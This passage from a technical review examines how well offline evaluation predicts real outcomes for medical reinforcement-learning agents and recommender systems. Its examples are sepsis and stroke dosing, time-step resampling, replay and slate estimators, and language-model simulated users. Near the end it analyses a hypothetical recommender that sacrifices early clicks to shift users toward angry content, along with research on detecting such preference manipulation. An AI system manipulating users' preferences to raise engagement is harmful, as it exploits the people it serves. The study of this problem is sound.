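Sepsis records also contain a hidden confounder that affects the patients closest to death. When doctors and families switch a patient to comfort care only, doctors withdraw vasopressors while the patient is getting worse. An agent trained on data that omit this decision can learn to reduce treatment as patients deteriorate. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tests for this by changing measurements in a patient's chart and checking whether the recommended dose changes as treatment guidelines say it should. One agent lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate, a marker of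 poor oxygen supply, rose. Another, trained with corrections for confounding, responded appropriately. The test can find a dangerous pattern that fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) would miss, but it doesn't measure how many patients the pattern would harm.

### Which estimators rank policies well?

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) cites Tang and Wiens's finding that FQE's rankings of policies had a correlation of 0.89 with the true rankings. The correlation was below 0.3 when policies were ranked by the values that each agent's own Q-function predicted. Those values are biased upward by the optimizer's curse, because the agent picks the actions that its Q-function rates most highly. FQE avoids some of this bias by fitting a new function after the policy is fixed.

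Rhee found a similar gap using the records of stroke patients. Across about 450 training runs, the agents' own Q-functions gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's. Rhee had no true values to compare them with, so these ratios measure only how much the two methods disagree. FQE could be too optimistic as well.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data from MIMIC-III. They kept most of the AI Clinician's data processing but replaced death within 90 days with death in hospital, which is more closely linked to the treatment. They also excluded patients with gaps in their records and removed a variable that recorded the fluid given in the current four-hour period, because it revealed part of the action the agent was supposed to choose.

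The agents' apparent performance changed considerably with the estimator and the reward. In some cases, a policy that chose doses at random scored higher than the trained agents. Those agents may really have been worse than random, but it seems more likely that the evaluation was unreliable. Simple policies can therefore help test an estimator before applying it to an agent. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) used such a check to select an estimator for insulin dosing in intensive care. Under that estimator, the trained agents scored about as well as clinicians, a more modest result than many earlier papers reported.

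*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluated sepsis policies in simulated rollouts that started from the states of patients held out of training. A random policy had an average reward of −8.27, well below the clinicians' policy and all the trained ones. This shows that the evaluation can identify a very bad policy, but it is much weaker evidence that the best-scoring agent would treat patients better than clinicians do.

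The choice of learned reward can change the result even when the data and the estimator stay the same. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment with deep reinforcement learning* inferred several rewards from clinicians' decisions and trained a policy on each. Estimated mortality was 14.5% for clinicians, 17.2% for the worst policy, and 14.7% for another. Combining the rewards behind those two policies produced the best policy, at 11.3%. Each estimate had a margin of about half a percentage point, far smaller than the differences caused by the choice of reward.

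Researchers have not settled on an estimator even for simpler problems. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* applied weighted importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) to three policies that all looked clinically plausible. The estimates varied substantially and their confidence intervals overlapped, so the results could not establish which policy was best.

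### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

Rhee's main study concerns drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. The records came from 20 large South Korean hospitals, and the main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after a change in national guidelines in 2018. The agent chose one of six drug combinations during acute treatment and again at discharge. Its state had 421 features, including the severity of the stroke on arrival.

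The main outcome was the modified Rankin Scale three months later, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward subtracted one-sixth of this score, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. Rhee tried 14 reward designs. One added a penalty if the patient got markedly worse within 72 hours. Others replaced the outcome with the difference between it and the outcome a separate model predicted from information available before treatment. If a patient with a severe stroke had a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3, the agent received credit for the one-point difference. The prediction model used 743 features and explained about 70% of the variation in outcomes.

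The table shows FQE's estimate of the agent's gain over physicians under six of the rewards. "Adjusted" means that Rhee subtracted the predicted outcome.

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 |
| Three-month outcome and early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Adjusted three-month outcome | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 |
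| Adjusted three-month outcome and adjusted early worsening | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Adjusted one-year outcome | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 | 0.843 |

The apparent gain of +0.0101 was tiny, although it would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing 14 rewards. Rhee takes one point on the Rankin scale, which equals 0.167 on the reward scale, as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The apparent gain was about 6% of that difference, and the gain after the full adjustment was 1.5% of it.

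Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. The three-month outcome depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke, which also influences which drugs physicians choose. The policy's estimated benefit can then include differences in prognosis that the drugs did not cause. In one test, Rhee adjusted only the three-month outcome and left the penalty for early worsening unchanged. The estimate fell from +0.0101 to −0.0065, which would suggest that the agent was significantly worse than physicians. Adjusting the penalty as well raised the estimate to +0.0025.

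The adjustment should not change a fixed policy's true gain over the physicians, because the predicted outcome depends only on information from before treatment, and subtracting it changes the agent's value and the physicians' value by the same amount. If FQE had accounted for severity perfectly, the estimated gain would have stayed the same too. The drop therefore suggests that FQE had not fully separated the effect of the drugs from the effect of severity. However, the adjusted reward also left out the extra terms for death and near-complete recovery, and training on it produced a new policy. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed to the drop.

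### Why the confounding check missed it

Rhee calculated an E-value, a common sensitivity check, for the gain of +0.0101. An E-value is how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole effect. It is usually expressed as a risk ratio, so a value of 2 means that the factor would have to double both risks. The result here was 18.37, which seems to rule out almost any plausible unmeasured factor. However, stroke severity was in the records and affected the estimate through the reward, and the E-value does not account for effects of that kind.

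The E-value itself also deserves some caution. Its formula needs a risk ratio, which Rhee obtained by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. Rhee acknowledges that this conversion is approximate and non-standard. A standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so even a trivial effect can have a huge E-value. A more usual conversion divides by the standard deviation of the outcome between patients, which was 1.7 points on the Rankin scale, or 0.28 on the reward scale. That gives an E-value of only about 1.2, which means quite weak hidden confounding could explain the gain.

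### What the adjustment cannot prove

Rhee describes the adjustment as a stress test, not an estimate of the drugs' causal effect. The adjustment can remove some real benefit along with the confounding. For example, if nearly all patients with an irregular heartbeat receive an effective drug, a model that predicts outcomes from their heartbeat will have learned the drug's benefit as part of their prognosis. Rhee estimates that this could hide up to 27% of the true effect. Correcting for the full 27% would raise the gain from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still clinically small.

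The adjustment also doesn't rule out hidden confounding, because the prediction model cannot account for factors missing from the records. A p-value of 0.291 doesn't prove there was no benefit, and the interval of −0.002 to 0.007 is consistent with a small one. The p-values come from 15 evaluations with overlapping training data, so they are less reliable than p-values from 15 independent tests would be.

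Other methods gave some support to the conclusion. In an analysis that modelled the outcomes of each treatment directly, without reinforcement learning, the adjustment removed 75% of the apparent benefit. It removed 90% among the 9,900 patients who had a reasonable chance of receiving either treatment. In a separate analysis of 32,583 patients, no treatment comparison showed a significant reduction in further strokes.

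Importance sampling was too unreliable to settle the question. Its effective sample size was 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, even though each patient had only two treatment decisions. Physicians chose the most common drug combination 35 times as often as the rarest, so there were few examples of some treatments the agent might recommend. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Over two decisions, this means that the estimated probability of at least one logged treatment was below about 1 in 30 million, which is too small to estimate from 45,000 patients. That weight alone would raise the average weight above 20 billion, when it should be about 1. A doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from the FQE estimate by 0.055, eight times the gain under the standard reward.

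Rhee therefore relied on FQE as the least problematic option. The study doesn't rule out that agents trained on records could improve stroke care. These hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement, and 98.3% of the agent's features barely changed between the two decisions. A setting with more varied treatment and more frequent measurements would give an agent more to learn from.

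### When the clock changes cause and effect

Most clinical agents learn from records that researchers have divided into equal time steps. Forty-three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed resampled their data this way. But clinicians don't act on a fixed schedule, and grouping events into steps can change their apparent order.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL at 1:30 pm and 220 at 2:10 pm. A nurse raises the insulin dose at 2:24, and by 2:50 glucose has fallen to 190. A researcher using hourly steps could pair the average glucose between 2:00 and 3:00 with that hour's dose change. The state given to the agent would then already include part of the dose's effect. Frost and colleagues cite *Off by a beat* (2026), by Tang, Yao and colleagues, for this problem in sepsis data. The recommended solution is to use measurements from the hour before the action.

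That solution can introduce another error. The agent would now see a patient's glucose rise from 120 to an average of 205 after an insulin increase, so the high reading that prompted the nurse to act looks like a result of the action. Frost and colleagues looked for such reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients receiving insulin. Nurses and doctors typically raised the dose 14 minutes after a high reading. If readings occur at random times, the reading and the dose increase will fall within the same hour about 77% of the time, and within the same four-hour step 94% of the time. In the actual records, resampling reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of these pairs. It also averaged away many episodes of high and low blood sugar, which are the most important events to count in a safety audit.

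Shorter steps may help, but not with every problem. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang compared several step lengths and got the best and most stable results with steps of one or two hours, instead of the usual four. These results depended on how they set up the training. They also judged the policies by off-policy evaluation, which doesn't show how the policies would perform on real patients.

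### A simulator built on physiology

To find out how much resampling matters, Frost and colleagues ran the agents in the UVA/Padova simulator, which represents people with type 1 diabetes. Each virtual patient has physiological characteristics such as insulin sensitivity and how fast food leaves the stomach. Equations then determine how glucose responds to meals and insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the simulator in place of animal studies before human trials of systems such as an artificial pancreas.

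This kind of simulator has two big advantages over a patient model learned from records. Its equations describe how insulin works in the body, so it can make reasonable predictions for doses that clinicians rarely give. Clinicians' judgement also can't confound the results, because the experimenter sets the dose and changes nothing else. The patient model of Wang and colleagues learned from doses that physicians chose for reasons that may not appear in the records. However, it can represent hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, which a simulator of type 1 diabetes was not built to do.

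Frost and colleagues modified a published version of the simulator with 30 virtual patients so that the time between decisions varied from 10 minutes to two hours. An agent of intermediate skill acted as the clinician and generated 10 million steps of data. They then trained new agents on the original data, on data resampled into two-hour or four-hour steps, and on data that split each decision into 10-minute steps. They ran the new agents on virtual patients not used in training.

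The best agents trained on the original data clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. All the agents trained on four-hour steps did worse than the clinician, and some scored up to 60% lower than agents trained on the original data. FQE did not reveal the problem because it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as those achieved by agents trained on two-hour or four-hour steps. It had learned from the same distorted data as the agents, so it gave high values to the same mistakes. Its predictions were fairly accurate when it used the original data.

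The predictions were also reasonably accurate for the data split into 10-minute steps, although most of the agents trained on those data did not beat the clinician. An auditor could therefore use the predictions to correctly reject one of these agents, but would have been misled about the agents trained on longer steps.

These effects may be larger or smaller in hospitals. The simulation chose the time between decisions at random, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient is in trouble. The agents also saw only a few variables, and richer hospital data might preserve some of the information that averaging removes. The number of runs that ended early is a poor measure of how often an agent caused dangerously low blood sugar. A run ended early for low blood sugar only when glucose fell below 10 mg/dL, and a real patient would be in serious danger long before that.

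Simulators can also reveal mistakes that a test on records might miss. Luo's thesis tested language models on insulin dosing in a simulated diabetes environment. When their instructions included clinical knowledge, the models sometimes matched or beat small agents trained by reinforcement learning. But in their reasoning they sometimes confused units of measurement or arrived at unsafe doses. A simulator can show how glucose responds to such a dose, even if hospital records contain no comparable case.

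### Tests in patients

In the review by Frost and colleagues, the three studies with human trials covered insulin dosing, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. Both studies that used simulators were about controlling blood sugar. None of the five was about sepsis, the subject of the AI Clinician and many of the papers that followed it.

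In the insulin study, Wang and colleagues trained an agent inside a patient model and tested it in stages. They first evaluated it on historical data using weighted importance sampling, and it scored higher than the other methods they tried. Next, an expert panel reviewed 226 doses for 40 patients. The agent's recommendations differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate physicians and 0.95 for senior physicians. This shows that the agent's advice resembled expert practice, but it doesn't establish whether the remaining differences were harmless.

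They then treated 16 patients in a trial without a comparison group. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had severe low blood sugar. Patients in hospital often improve with ordinary care, so the trial cannot show how much of the fall was due to the agent. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe low blood sugar could have been as high as 17%. Only the later trial by Ying and colleagues, described above, had a comparison group.

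These results are encouraging, but they don't show how accurate the offline estimate was. The importance-sampling result compared the agent with other algorithms, and the trial measured a change in glucose. Before treatment began, Wang and colleagues could have used the patient model to forecast the 16 patients' average glucose under the agent, then compared that forecast with the 8.6 mmol/L they later observed. The model's typical error for a single reading, 2.13 mmol/L, was almost as large as the 2.5 mmol/L fall in the trial, although a forecast averaged over many readings could be more accurate.

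Such comparisons of forecast and outcome are rare in healthcare. At most three of the 50 reviewed studies could have compared the two in people. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) warns that agents can look good in development and fail after deployment, in part because their performance is sensitive to training settings. But that study also evaluated its own policy on historical data, which came from a single hospital.

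The OVISS study (2025) trained and evaluated an agent on historical data to learn when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors, argues that such agents avoid confounding better than a typical study of past records because they can use information that changes over time. That does not help with decisions missing from the records, such as a move to comfort care.

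Trials are easier to run when a bad action does little damage. The REINFORCE trial used reinforcement learning to choose text messages that encouraged people with diabetes to take their medication, and electronic pill bottles measured whether they did. Even so, *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports that the results varied more between people than the researchers had expected. They had planned the trial to detect a 10% difference in adherence. A trial of that size could probably not have confirmed or refuted an offline estimate of a 5% improvement.

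## What has happened in recommender systems?

Recommender systems choose what to show people, such as the next video, a news story or a playlist. Their developers can compare offline estimates with real outcomes far more often than hospitals can. A platform can show some users randomly chosen items and log the probability of each choice, so it knows the behaviour policy exactly. Later it can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new recommender and compares the results. A poor recommendation usually does little harm beyond a lost click, so platforms run these tests routinely and accumulate past results.

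### Replaying logged recommendations

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) describes a method called replay and applies it to Yahoo's front page. The site first shows some visitors an article picked uniformly at random from a pool. To evaluate a new recommender, the auditor goes through these visits in order and checks which article the recommender would have picked. If it matches the article the visitor saw, the auditor keeps the visit and lets the recommender learn from the outcome; otherwise, the auditor discards the visit. The estimated click rate is the share of kept visits that led to a click.

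With 20 articles in the pool, replay keeps one visit in 20, so a million logged visits provide about 50,000 useful ones. For a recommender that doesn't learn during replay, this is single-step weighted importance sampling, where matching visits have a weight of 20 and the others zero. Li and colleagues found that their estimates agreed closely with click rates from live use. The conditions were favourable because the logs covered every article and each visit counted as a separate decision.

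Most companies can't afford to show random items to many people. *Offline A/B Testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem at the advertising company Criteo. If the logged policy rarely showed a product that the new one favours, a few sales get very large weights. Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias. With a cap of 20, a sale whose correct weight is 100 counts for only a fifth of what it should. The bias is worst for recommenders that differ most from the old one, so it can hide a real improvement. Gilotte and colleagues designed estimators that correct for the capping separately in different groups of situations. These agreed with the company's past A/B tests better than the standard estimators did.

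Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019) compared offline and live results for playlist recommendations at Spotify in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*. They found that properly corrected offline estimates correlated well with A/B tests and were likely to identify the best candidates for live testing. This is evidence that offline estimates can rank algorithms, but not that the estimates' absolute values are accurate.

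Some comparisons of this kind are very small. Madan's *Offline Evaluation using Interactions to Decide Cross-selling Recommendations Algorithm* reports that offline metrics designed for a food-delivery company could predict the direction of live results, but this is based on three A/B tests, and random guessing would get all three directions right one time in eight.

### Why ranked lists are harder

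Many platforms show a whole list of items, called a slate, at once. Suppose a page has five slots, and the logging policy fills each slot at random from its own pool of 20 items. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible pages. If the new recommender always shows a given user the same page, only about three of 10 million logged page views will match its choice, and each match gets a weight of 3.2 million. Long treatment histories create a similar problem, except that the ratios are multiplied across time steps instead of slots.

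Slate estimators reduce the variance by assuming something about how people respond to lists. Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Slate Recommendation*, assume that the expected reward for a page is the sum of separate contributions from its slots. The auditor doesn't have to know what these contributions are. If the logging policy fills the $K$ slots independently, the estimate is

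$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\Big(1-K+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_{ik}\Big)$$

where $G_i$ is the reward for page view $i$, and $\rho_{ik}$ is the probability that the new recommender would put the logged item in slot $k$, divided by the logging policy's probability of doing so. A page with one matching slot now provides some information, even if the other four differ.

Other estimators use the clicks in each slot separately. They may assume that a click depends only on the item in that slot, or that people read from the top, so a click also depends on the items above it. The table shows how much these assumptions matter in the example.

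| Assumption | Average squared weight | Effective page views from 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends on the whole page | 3,200,000 | 3 |
| A click in slot 3 depends on slots 1 to 3 | 8,000 | 1,250 |
| The page's reward is a sum over slots | 96 | 104,000 |
| A click depends only on its own slot | 20 | 500,000 |

The gain is real only if the assumption holds. Suppose five videos of the same football goal are each popular when shown among other videos. An estimator that adds up the value of each slot will predict that a page with all five is excellent, although most people would watch the goal once and leave. The effective sample size would still be high, because it measures variance and not the error caused by the assumption.

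In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) tried to avoid needing logged slates by asking language models which of two slates a user would prefer. They found that off-policy estimates were reliable only when the platform's goal matched the behaviour in the logs. For example, reweighting recorded plays doesn't show how much users value variety. The language models' rankings of recommenders stayed stable when the researchers changed the importance of relevance, novelty and diversity.

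Bonin and colleagues checked the models' choices against a score computed from logged behaviour on Spotify and a news site. They also tested whether the choices were consistent. For example, swapping two slates should reverse the answer, and a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A model could pass these consistency tests and still choose badly, for example by always picking the slate with the longest titles. The researchers present their method as a way to pick candidates for live tests, not as a replacement for them.

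### Off-policy estimates inside live tests

Off-policy methods can also make A/B tests more efficient. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) begins with a constructed test environment in which recommender B is truly better than recommender A. Comparing average rewards in a simulated A/B test picked the wrong recommender in 27.5% of 10,000 trials. Surprisingly, importance sampling on logs from A alone was wrong in only 9.1%, although its estimates for the individual recommenders were less precise.

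The explanation lies in the variance of a difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A-\hat V_B)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat V_A,\hat V_B)$$

In an A/B test, different people see A and B, so the errors are independent and their covariance is zero. Offline estimates for both recommenders come from the same people. If those people happened to click more than usual, both estimates are too high, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose B is better by 0.5 and each average in an A/B test has a standard error of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, A will have the higher average 36% of the time. Offline estimates with standard errors of 1.5, but with errors correlated at 0.9, would rank A higher only 23% of the time.

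Konishi and colleagues used this idea to get more from live data. They define an imaginary recommender M that lies between A and B, estimate the difference between A and M from A's users, and estimate the difference between M and B from B's users. With importance sampling and $n$ users in each group, the sum is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in A}\Big(1-\frac{\pi_M(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_A(a_i\mid x_i)}\Big)r_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in B}\Big(\frac{\pi_M(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_B(a_i\mid x_i)}-1\Big)r_i$$

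where $x_i$ is what the platform knows about the user, $a_i$ the item shown and $r_i$ the reward. If all three recommenders would show an item with the same probability, its weight is zero. Clicks on that item say nothing about which recommender is better, but in an ordinary A/B test they still add noise. In experiments based on real video-recommendation logs, the method made as few wrong choices as existing approaches did with twice as much A/B data.

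The method still needs data from both groups, so real users have to see the new recommender. It can halve the number of users exposed, which helps if the recommender turns out to be harmful, but it can't provide the evidence for starting the test. The method also helps in choosing between two similar recommenders, but in the constructed test the A/B averages still gave better estimates of how well each one performed, and an auditor needs those estimates to check an absolute limit on harm.

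### Simulated users

A simulated user is a dynamics model of a person. In recent systems, a language model receives a profile and past choices, reads a page of recommendations and decides whether to click, move on or leave. It can respond to an item that no user has seen, whereas reweighting logged data can't estimate how users would respond to such an item.

Researchers at Woven by Toyota have tested a series of these systems against real experiments. The earliest, *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025), gives each simulated user a personality and a memory. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes ContextSim, which adds a daily schedule that determines where each user is, what they have been doing and how much they can spend when they open the app. In one simulation for the Tokyo area, use of the recommender clustered in the business district in the afternoon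 and spread towards the suburbs at night.

For the main comparison, the team used 55 past A/B tests from a large food-recommendation platform. They created one simulated user for each real user in a test and gave it only information from before the test began. They ran every recommendation strategy on the simulated users and recorded the average number of pages visited, the platform's main business measure. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between simulated and real outcomes across the 55 tests. ContextSim had a significantly higher correlation than SimUSER and two older simulators. The paper plots the correlations but doesn't give their values in the text.

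Even a very high correlation would not show that the simulator can pick the better strategy within a test, because the outcomes appear to be page counts rather than differences between strategies. People in some tests may have browsed much more than people in others, and a simulator could get a high correlation just by predicting that difference. Suppose each of 55 tests compares two strategies, and the tests differ greatly in average page count. If the simulator ranked the tests correctly but put the two strategies in the wrong order every time, the rank correlation over all 110 page counts would still be 0.9995. How often the simulator picks the winner within a test is a more useful measure for deciding which strategy to launch.

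Bougie and colleagues also used simulators to choose settings for the platform's recommender, then measured the results after deployment. The standard offline method in the table scores a recommender by whether it ranks items that users chose in the past near the top.

| How the settings were chosen | Share of items viewed | Pages visited | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.521 | 3.21 | 3.82 |
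| Standard offline score | 0.535 | 3.26 | 3.86 |
| SimUSER | 0.561 | 3.87 | 4.09 |
| ContextSim | 0.589 | 4.15 | 4.24 |

If the four groups were comparable, ContextSim's settings increased the number of pages visited by 29%. But the paper gives no margins of error. The first three rows are also identical to those published with *SimUSER* a year earlier, so the last row may come from a later deployment, when the users or the season could have differed. The project's web page, *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), reports an average of 3.91 liked items per user for ContextSim's settings, while the paper reports 6.12. The result is promising, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison with published margins of error.

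Other groups also report good agreement between simulated and real results. *LLMEvalRec* (Ma, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) simulated news readers and got a rank correlation of 0.97 with real evaluation rankings, compared with 0.4 and −0.05 for two older simulators. Shopify's *SimGym* builds artificial shoppers from each shop's logs and has them use two versions of the shop in a browser. Shopify reports that it accurately predicted the direction and relative size of changes in how often people added products to their carts.

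### A test against 67 marketing experiments

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) provide a stricter check by comparing their simulator with forecasts that use no information about the test. The two Amazon researchers took 67 comparisons from past marketing experiments in which the company had changed the text, images or layout of a promotion. For each comparison, they created 1,000 simulated customers based on real participants and showed each of them both versions, which is impossible with real people under identical conditions.

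The simulator predicted the correct direction for 70% of the comparisons, or about 47 of 67. Always predicting a positive effect would have been right for 57%, or about 38. Real experiments are noisy, so a repeat of the same experiment would agree with the original only about 69% of the time. The simulator therefore seems to perform as well as another real experiment. But it tended to predict positive effects, and most of the real effects were positive, so part of its score may come from a bias toward positive predictions. The score has a standard error of six percentage points, which puts it only about two standard errors above that of always predicting a positive effect.

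The simulator was little better than chance for deciding whether to launch a change. When the researchers sorted the results into launch, harmful or inconclusive, the simulated and real decisions agreed 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. This was mainly because the simulated customers reacted too strongly. The average error was several times the size of a typical real effect, so many changes with little effect looked like clear successes or failures.

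To correct this, Hut and Masoero ran the simulator on a period before each experiment and compared its predictions with what the same customers had done. They learned a correction from these data and applied it to the simulated experiment. In 16 experiments, the correction reduced the squared error, after subtracting measurement noise, by a factor of about 77.

Much of that improvement may come from making every prediction smaller. When most real effects are tiny, predicting zero for every test would also give a small squared error but would be useless for choosing between versions. The correction also uses data from a period when customers saw only the old version. It can fix a simulator whose customers click too often, but that data doesn't show how customers respond to a change.

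### Does matching past clicks show that a simulator will predict new ones?

In *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), the Woven by Toyota team trained simulated users on recorded behaviour more directly. The language model first learns to predict which page follows each action. Then, for each action a person took, it looks at where three alternatives would have led and explains in writing why the person's choice was better. It trains on these explanations and the real choices.

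On recorded shopping sessions, AlignUSER predicted the exact next action 51.5% of the time, and a version with extra memory reached 52.9%. Accuracy was 24.2% for SimUSER and 21.5% for GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model. AlignUSER's accuracy fell to 37.3% without the comparisons with alternative actions. The version with extra memory also had the highest correlation with the 55 food-recommendation tests among the simulators in the AlignUSER paper, which did not include ContextSim.

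An auditor doesn't need to predict each person's exact actions if the mistakes average out. AlignUSER's simulated shoppers visited 5.1 pages per session, close to the 5.3 of real shoppers. Their purchase rate was off by 2.5 percentage points, which would be large if a new recommender changed the rate by a tenth of a point. The error would matter less if it were the same for the old and new recommenders, but an auditor can't check this with data from only one of them.

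Two simulators can also match the same logs perfectly but make different predictions about a new policy. Suppose a site always puts cooking videos first, and users click on them 30% of the time. In one simulator, users click because they are interested in cooking, and in the other, because the videos are at the top of the page. If a new recommender puts news first, the first simulator predicts that people will still look for the cooking videos, while the second predicts that 30% will click on the news. Showing the videos in random order for a small amount of traffic would reveal which simulator is right, whereas more logs from the old recommender would not. Randomised logs therefore remain valuable even to an auditor who uses simulated users.

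The usual scores for simulators don't test this. One measures how well simulated users recognise which items their real counterparts had interacted with. ContextSim was right 82.4% of the time for films when half the items were real choices, and 71.2% when only one in ten was. In the second case, answering "no" to everything would be right 90% of the time. For another common score, a language model rates how human the behaviour looks. SimUSER got 4.05 out of 5 on the shopping data, although it predicted the next action correctly less than a quarter of the time.

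New products are a particular concern because the language model already has biases about familiar ones. In a ContextSim experiment, replacing only the brand name Neutrogena with an invented one reduced the product's simulated likes from 468 to 332. Real shoppers may also prefer brands they know, but the experiment doesn't show whether their preference is as strong. AlignUSER warns that its simulated users may extrapolate poorly to situations people rarely encounter, which are the ones a very different recommender is most likely to produce.

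The best way to check a simulator is to record its predictions for a new policy before the policy goes live. Predicting the results of past A/B tests comes close if the simulator uses only information from before each test, as in the 55 food experiments. But these tests mostly cover changes that a company considered safe enough to try on its customers, so they provide little evidence about recommenders that a company would be afraid to launch.

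### Harms that clicks do not record

Even a perfect forecast of clicks can miss the harm an auditor cares about. In the food experiments, more page visits counted as success, but people may visit more pages because they enjoy browsing or because they can't find anything they want to eat. On a video site, long sessions can come from satisfied viewers or from people who later regret the time they spent, and in both cases more click data won't show which explanation is right.

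Simulated users can report how satisfied they are, and in all three Woven by Toyota papers they rate their experience from 1 to 10. These ratings are a learned reward, so they need checking against real people's ratings. They are especially doubtful as evidence about harms that develop over months, because the simulated sessions are short.

One such harm is a change in what people want. Suppose a recommender shows a user one video per session, and the user clicks on half of the videos in a varied feed. In a feed of angry political videos, the user clicks on only 30% during the first 20 sessions, but then comes to like them and clicks on 80%. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the varied feed is worth 50 discounted clicks and the angry feed about 71. An agent that plans far enough ahead will accept fewer clicks early on to change the user's preferences. With γ = 0.9, the later clicks count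 for less, and the varied feed is worth 5.0 compared with 3.6 for the angry feed.

An error-free off-policy estimate would also favour the angry feed at γ = 0.99, because the reward counts every click equally, whether the feed satisfied an existing preference or created a new one. If we instead scored each video by the user's original preferences, the angry feed would be worth only 30. But this would also undervalue tastes that people acquire through exposure and are glad to have, such as jazz or mathematics.

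In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate, before deployment, how a recommender would shift users' preferences. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen. To predict the next choice well, the network has to track how each user's preferences change. They then ran new recommenders against this user model and looked at the preferences it predicted over time. This is a rollout in which the user's preferences are part of the state.

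"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" compares the predicted shifts in users' preferences with a set of "safe shifts", which the auditor has to define. One option is to use the way preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence as a baseline. A recommender can then be trained to earn engagement while keeping users' preferences close to that baseline. The baseline has to be estimated, because platforms rarely have data on people whom no recommender has influenced.

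The user model assumes that choices reveal preferences through a known rule, under which people are more likely to choose items that suit them better. So someone who clicks on a shocking headline out of curiosity and regrets it would appear to like shocking headlines. Training the model also requires logs from recommenders varied enough to show how different content changes people. If every past recommender promoted angry videos, researchers couldn't tell from the logs which changes the videos caused and which would have happened anyway.

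Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The learned model gave good estimates of those preferences and of how they would shift under new recommenders, and penalizing unsafe shifts prevented manipulation while still allowing engagement. The method can therefore work when people behave roughly as the researchers assumed, but the experiments did not test how accurate the estimates would be for real users, whose preferences nobody can observe directly.

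The newer simulators do not fill this gap. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie and colleagues say that longer-term settings may require a model of lasting preference change, especially when the simulator is used to help train recommenders that influence users over time. *AlignUSER* covers sessions of a few dozen steps and notes that social media feeds may need further components. None of the comparisons with the 55 food experiments measured whether people's tastes had changed.

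A test on real users would have to randomly assign people to different recommenders for months and survey them before and after. It could then show both groups the same feed for a while, so that any remaining difference in their choices would reflect a lasting change rather than different content. Platforms with a legal duty to assess such risks can't rely on an ordinary A/B test, because it doesn't show whether users' preferences have changed. In the example, neither a 20-session test nor a 100-session test would detect the change in the user's preferences. The shorter test would favour the varied feed by ten clicks to six, and the longer one would favour the angry feed by 70 to 50.

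## How well do simulated trials predict robots and language-model agents?

An auditor can test a recommender on simulated users before real people see it. Auditors of robots and language-model agents use the same method with different simulators. A learned model simulates the consequences of the agent's actions, and a grader judges the result.

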